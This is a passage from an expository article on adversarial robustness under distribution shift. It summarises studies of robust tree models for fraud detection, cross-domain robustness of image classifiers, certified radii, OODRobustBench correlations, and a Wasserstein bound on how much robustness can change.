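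The tests used IEEE-CIS payments, applications from a bank account fraud dataset, and simulated card purchases. All three had equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate records, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary trees and the second is for trees with robust embeddings.

| Dataset (attack budget) | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
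| IEEE-CIS ($10) | Random forest | 83.6% → 81.0% | 48.0% → 81.0% |
| IEEE-CIS ($10) | LightGBM | 81.2% → 79.3% | 53.9% → 78.5% |
| Bank account fraud ($1) | Random forest | 72.3% → 65.8% | 42.8% → 65.8% |
| Bank account fraud ($1) | LightGBM | 74.1% → 68.1% | 49.2% → 67.5% |
| Card purchases ($100) | Random forest | 78.0% → 73.4% | 55.2% → 66.7% |
| Card purchases ($100) | LightGBM | 83.1% → 79.6% | 69.9% → 72.5% |

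Making models robust lowers clean accuracy by about two points on IEEE-CIS and about six points on the bank account data. On the card purchases, LightGBM loses 3.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 2.6 points of robust accuracy, so a bank that rarely faces attacks might be better off without the defence.

The trees can outperform a robust neural network. On IEEE-CIS, adversarial training gave the network 74.9% clean and 72.6% robust accuracy, both lower than LightGBM's figures with the embeddings. The embeddings are "universal" in that they work with different kinds of model, but each dataset still needs its own because the categories and their prices differ.

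A test on the bank account data shows that the trees need both robust embeddings and merging. With robust embeddings alone, a boosted tree model had a robust accuracy of 48.3%, about the same as with random embeddings. Merging raised it to as much as 70.9%, but merging random embeddings did not help. Using embeddings from FT-Transformer instead of TabNet also raised LightGBM's robust accuracy on the same data from 67.5% to 71.4% and its clean accuracy from 68.1% to 71.4%.

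## Robust image classifiers on unseen domains

A lender has to learn new robust embeddings for each table, and Ding and colleagues trained a new network for each altered version of MNIST and CIFAR-10. A harder test is to train a network once and then attack it, unchanged, on images from a source absent from its training data. The new images still have pixels on the same scale and show the same classes, so a robust network has a better chance of staying robust than a loan model would on a table with different columns.

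### Training on some domains, testing on another

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) ran this test on image collections divided into domains, each with its own style or setting. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers trained a network on all domains but one, giving equal weight to clean and PGD-altered images, and then tested it on the remaining domain without further training. The test attack was AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

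The first figure in each cell is for new images from the training domains, and the second is for the unseen domain. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Domains differ in | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that withstand attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | style | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome | style | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
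| VLCS | photo collection | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| TerraIncognita | camera location | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% |
| CAMELYON17 | hospital | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 87% → 67% |

Networks with ordinary training scored below 1% under attack in every unseen domain, so nearly all the robustness there must come from adversarial training on the other domains.

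On the first three datasets, most of the loss in robust accuracy occurs because the network misclassifies more unaltered images from the unseen domain. Its correct answers are almost as hard to overturn as on familiar domains. TerraIncognita, a dataset of wild animals photographed by fixed cameras, is a clear exception to the researchers' general conclusion that robustness carries over. At a new camera location, only one in seven correct answers remains correct under attack.

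In CAMELYON17, the medical test, the network has to decide whether an image of tissue contains a tumour. The researchers trained it on images from four hospitals and tested it on a fifth. Clean accuracy fell by only four points, but robust accuracy fell by 22. If the fifth hospital checked the network only on its own unaltered images, it would find accuracy almost as good as promised and miss the larger loss. The task has only two possible answers, so if both are equally common, a model that ignored the image would score 50% under any attack, only 11 points below the network's robust accuracy of 61%.

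The researchers repeated their experiments with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises the network for giving different outputs on the clean and altered versions of an image. TRADES gave higher robust accuracy than PGD training on all five datasets, in both the training domains and the unseen one. But on PACS its lead shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3, which is within the variation between runs.

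Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy in the unseen domains. On PACS, accuracy was 80.2% with ordinary training, 75.3% with PGD and 72.3% with TRADES. Earlier work had found that robust networks adapt better to new tasks, but those networks could train on some data from the new task.

### Certificates in a new domain

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so Alhamoud and colleagues also measured certified robustness. They used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. No change with an ℓ2 size below

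R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can alter that answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely class, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64. If p₁ falls to 0.7 and p₂ rises to 0.3, the radius shrinks to 0.26.

A certificate applies to one image and one network, so it holds wherever the image came from. In a new domain, though, the radii may be smaller and more of the guaranteed answers may be wrong. On PACS, the average certified radius fell by only about 6% in the unseen domain, while robust accuracy fell by a quarter. These results are consistent if, as the researchers say, the radius is averaged over correctly classified images, because that average leaves out the images the network now gets wrong. At the unseen hospital, certified accuracy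 fell four times as much as on PACS.

The same approach can certify a prediction against rotating, shifting or rescaling the image, and much of that robustness also held in the unseen domains. A vision transformer, a stronger network than the standard one, had larger certified radii in those domains.

### Visual similarity did not predict the loss

A network might lose less robustness when new images resemble its training images, which would help predict the loss in advance. Alhamoud and colleagues tested this on PACS with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. A higher FID means the sets are less alike.

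By this measure, photographs were the least similar to the other three domains, yet certified robustness carried over best to them. For robustness to shifting the image, the average certified radius was slightly larger on photographs than in the training domains. A version of FID designed to be more robust was no better at predicting the result.

Four domains is a small sample, and the networks had already seen photographs because they were pretrained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. FID was used to compare the photographs only with the paintings, cartoons and sketches used in later training, so the comparison may have left out the most relevant training data.

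### Keeping the order and keeping the level

Several studies have compared many models on the same shifted data. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) attacked robust CIFAR-10 networks from their leaderboard on three variants of the dataset: new images collected in the same way, images shrunk from ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on the variants.

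Such a correlation is evidence about the order of the models, which can stay the same while all of them become less robust, as in the earlier example of two lenders. To see how the correlation behaves, suppose three models have these robust accuracies:

| Model | Original data | First new dataset | Second new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 48% | 66% |
| B | 60% | 41% | 68% |
| C | 50% | 34% | 49% |

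On the first new dataset, each figure is 0.7 times the original, minus 1. The figures therefore lie exactly on a straight line, and R², the share of the variation that such a line explains, is 1, although every model has lost about a third of its robustness. On the second new dataset, the levels are almost as high as before, but A and B have changed places and R² is only 0.66. Someone choosing between the models needs their order to stay the same, while someone deciding whether A is safe enough to use needs its level to stay the same. A high R² helps with the second decision only if the line itself is known.

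### 706 models under 23 shifts

The evidence from RobustBench covered 39 networks of similar design. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models, most of which they had trained themselves, on 23 kinds of shift. Eight are alternative image collections, four each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other 15 are corruptions such as noise, fog and low contrast, each at five strengths. AutoAttack would have been too slow for so many tests, so they used an attack about 32 times as fast. On unshifted images, its results differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 0.16 points.

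For most shifts, R² between robust accuracy on the original and the shifted data was above 0.9. Robust accuracy was still lower on the shifted data, by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. Some shifts caused much larger drops than average, with the ℓ∞ models losing 30 points in fog and 38 on artistic renditions of the CIFAR-10 classes.

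Six of the published CIFAR-10 models show both effects. The ranks refer to robust accuracy on the original data.

| Rank | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, shifted | Loss in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 26.3 | 63% |
| 10 | 64.7% | 39.6% | 25.1 | 61% |
| 22 | 60.9% | 35.1% | 25.8 | 58% |
| 26 | 60.1% | 38.2% | 21.9 | 64% |
| 76 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 21.0 | 60% |
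| 111 | 43.3% | 25.3% | 18.0 | 58% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the most robust models degrade the most on unseen domains, and describe this as diminishing returns. This is true in percentage points, but the most robust model in the table keeps a slightly larger share of its robustness than the least robust one. About half of the most robust model's loss comes from additional errors on images that haven't been attacked, where its accuracy falls from 93.2% to 76.0%. The other half comes from its correct answers being easier for an attack to change.

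The models keep their order except for those ranked 22nd and 26th. The 22nd lost 46 points of robust accuracy under one type of noise, compared with nine for the average model. The researchers did not find out why. Similar exceptions occur on ImageNet, where the model ranked 14th on the original data did better on the shifted data than those ranked eighth to 13th.

Small differences in robust accuracy predict performance on shifted data even less reliably. The CIFAR-10 models ranked third to sixth have robust accuracies between 66.2% and 67.7% on the original data, but on the shifted data they all score between 42.3% and 42.7%, in nearly the reverse order. The correlation was also weaker for noise, fog, low contrast and the artistic renditions, and it weakened further when Li and colleagues left out the poorer models. An overall R² above 0.9 is therefore partly due to the wide range of models,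 and it is less useful for choosing between the two or three best.

The strength of a shift may matter too. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), which is about ordinary accuracy, reports that one model's advantage over another can vanish when the same kind of shift gets only slightly stronger. An average over five strengths would hide such changes. Still, the ranking of models is far more stable here than on the fraud detection tables, where it changed with the dataset and with how invalid records were treated.

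Clean accuracy cannot replace a measurement of robustness. Among the CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy on the original data had no evident correlation with robust accuracy on the shifted data. Handling corruptions such as fog and blur is also evidently different from resisting an attacker. One network designed to handle corruptions classified 83.5% of the shifted images correctly, but only 0.5% under attack.

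### How far the line goes

Because the relation is close to a straight line, Li and colleagues extended it to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original data. For CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ attacks, they predicted 66% robust accuracy on the shifted data. The first and last rows of the table give a similar estimate. Between those rows, robust accuracy rises by 27.4 points on the original data and 19.1 on the shifted data, or about 0.7 points for each point. At that rate, raising the best model by the 29.3 points it needs to reach 100% on the original data would bring it to about 65% on the shifted data. The prediction for ImageNet is only 43%. In fog on ImageNet, robust accuracy rises by only about one point for every ten points gained on the original data.

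These ceilings assume that the trend continues well beyond any existing model, and new training methods could change the trend. Larger models and extra training data mostly moved results along the trend line, though a few methods did somewhat better than the line predicts.

Fitting the line requires correct labels for the shifted images, which a new user may not have. Measuring how often models agree may avoid this problem, because it requires no labels. Li and colleagues found that how often two robust models agree under attack on the original data predicts how often they agree on the shifted data, with an R² of 0.99 for newly collected images and 0.95 for one type of noise. Earlier research had used the same idea to estimate ordinary accuracy.

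These results cover new data under a familiar kind of attack. When Li and colleagues kept the original data and changed the attack, the classifiers' ranking was much less reliable. Robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack hardly predicted robust accuracy under two attacks outside the ℓp family, one of which bends the image slightly.

### A limit on how much robustness can change

The correlations describe what happened to existing models. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a limit that applies to every classifier. They measure robustness by distance:

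Rob(f, D) = the average, over (x, y) drawn from D, of r(x)

where r(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier f does not label y. For an input that f already gets wrong, r(x) is zero. This average robustness differs from robust accuracy, which counts the inputs whose distance exceeds a fixed budget.

To compare two distributions D and D′, pair every input from D with an input of the same class from D′, so that the pairs use up both distributions exactly. The conditional Wasserstein distance, W(D, D′), is the average distance within pairs under the pairing that makes this average smallest. If every class is equally common in both distributions, then

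| Rob(f, D) − Rob(f, D′) | ≤ W(D, D′)

The proof uses the fact that moving an input changes its distance to the nearest error by at most the distance moved. If x and its partner x′ are a distance t apart, and the nearest error to x′ is r(x′) away, then by the triangle inequality that error is at most r(x′) + t from x, so r(x) ≤ r(x′) + t. The same argument works with x and x′ swapped. Within each pair, the two distances to the nearest error therefore differ by at most t, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

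Take a classifier that looks only at an image's average brightness, from 0 to 1, and answers "day" above 0.5 and "night" otherwise. Three cameras each take two photographs by day and two by night:

| Camera | Day | Night | Distances to nearest error | Average robustness | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.275 | 100% |
| Second (darker) | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.275 | 75% |
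| Third (less contrast) | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.175 | 50% |

The second and third cameras are both at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the first, because each photograph moves by 0.1. Average robustness falls by 0.1 with the third camera, which is the maximum under the bound, but stays the same with the second because the night photographs gain as much as the day photographs lose. Robust accuracy, the figure that most studies report, falls with both cameras and halves with the third. It can therefore change a lot even when average robustness changes little.

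The pairing does give a weaker guarantee for robust accuracy. For any distance t, at most a fraction W/t of the pairs are more than t apart. Robust accuracy on the new data at budget ε is therefore at least the robust accuracy on the old data at budget ε + t, minus W/t. For example, if W is 0.01 and t is 0.1, a model that scores 60% on the old data at budget ε + 0.1 scores at least 50% on the new data at budget ε.

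### Does the bound explain the results on images?

Sehwag and colleagues proved that no tighter limit on the change in robustness holds for every distribution. For any classifier, moving each input straight towards its nearest error creates a new distribution that reaches the limit. They also tested the limit on ten artificial Gaussian classes in 128 dimensions, where the Wasserstein distance is easy to bound, and the change in robustness stayed below it.

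For real images, the limit is probably too loose to be very useful. If fog changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, the image moves an ℓ2 distance of 5.5, eleven times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A limit that large would most likely allow a robust network to lose all its robustness. The networks in *OODRobustBench* kept more than half of their robustness on average, so the amount they kept must depend on something besides this distance, such as the direction in which images move.

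The Wasserstein distance is also hard to estimate from samples. Sehwag and colleagues needed an estimate to decide which image generator produces the best extra training data. For each of seven generators, they trained a separate network on a million synthetic images, then attacked it on real CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy ranged from 32.4% to 53.1%. The best network beat one trained on the 50,000 real images, which reached 48.7%, presumably because the synthetic set was 20 times as large.

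FID failed to predict the order here as well. StyleGAN's images scored as the most realistic, but the network trained on them reached only 45.0%, while the one trained on images from DDPM, a diffusion model, reached 53.1%. Sehwag and colleagues instead trained a second kind of network to tell real images from synthetic ones while an attacker altered both. The faster its accuracy fell as the attacker's budget grew, the closer they judged the two sets to be. This measure put all seven generators in the right order. In theory, it gives only a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance, so a low value does not prove that two distributions are close. The test was also small, with seven generators and one dataset.

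### From photographs to loan files

The theorem compares one classifier on two distributions over the same inputs, with the same classes and distance measure, so it does not establish whether robustness on photographs carries over to loan files. An image classifier cannot take a loan application as input, and there is no meaningful distance between a photograph and a loan application.

Two lenders that use the same fields come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, but the classes must also be equally common, so the theorem doesn't apply if the lenders' default rates differ. They would also need to scale their columns the same way and use the same distance between "rents" and "owns".

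Fields that an applicant cannot change cause a further difficulty. The proof assumes that an attacker who starts at x can reach any error near x′, but an applicant with a credit bureau score of 660 cannot submit an application with a score of 700. The proof would still work if the distance between applications with different bureau scores were set to infinity. But if the distribution of scores among defaulters differed even slightly between the two lenders, some defaulters at one lender would have to be matched with defaulters at the other who had different scores. The Wasserstein distance would then be infinite, and the bound would allow any change in robustness.
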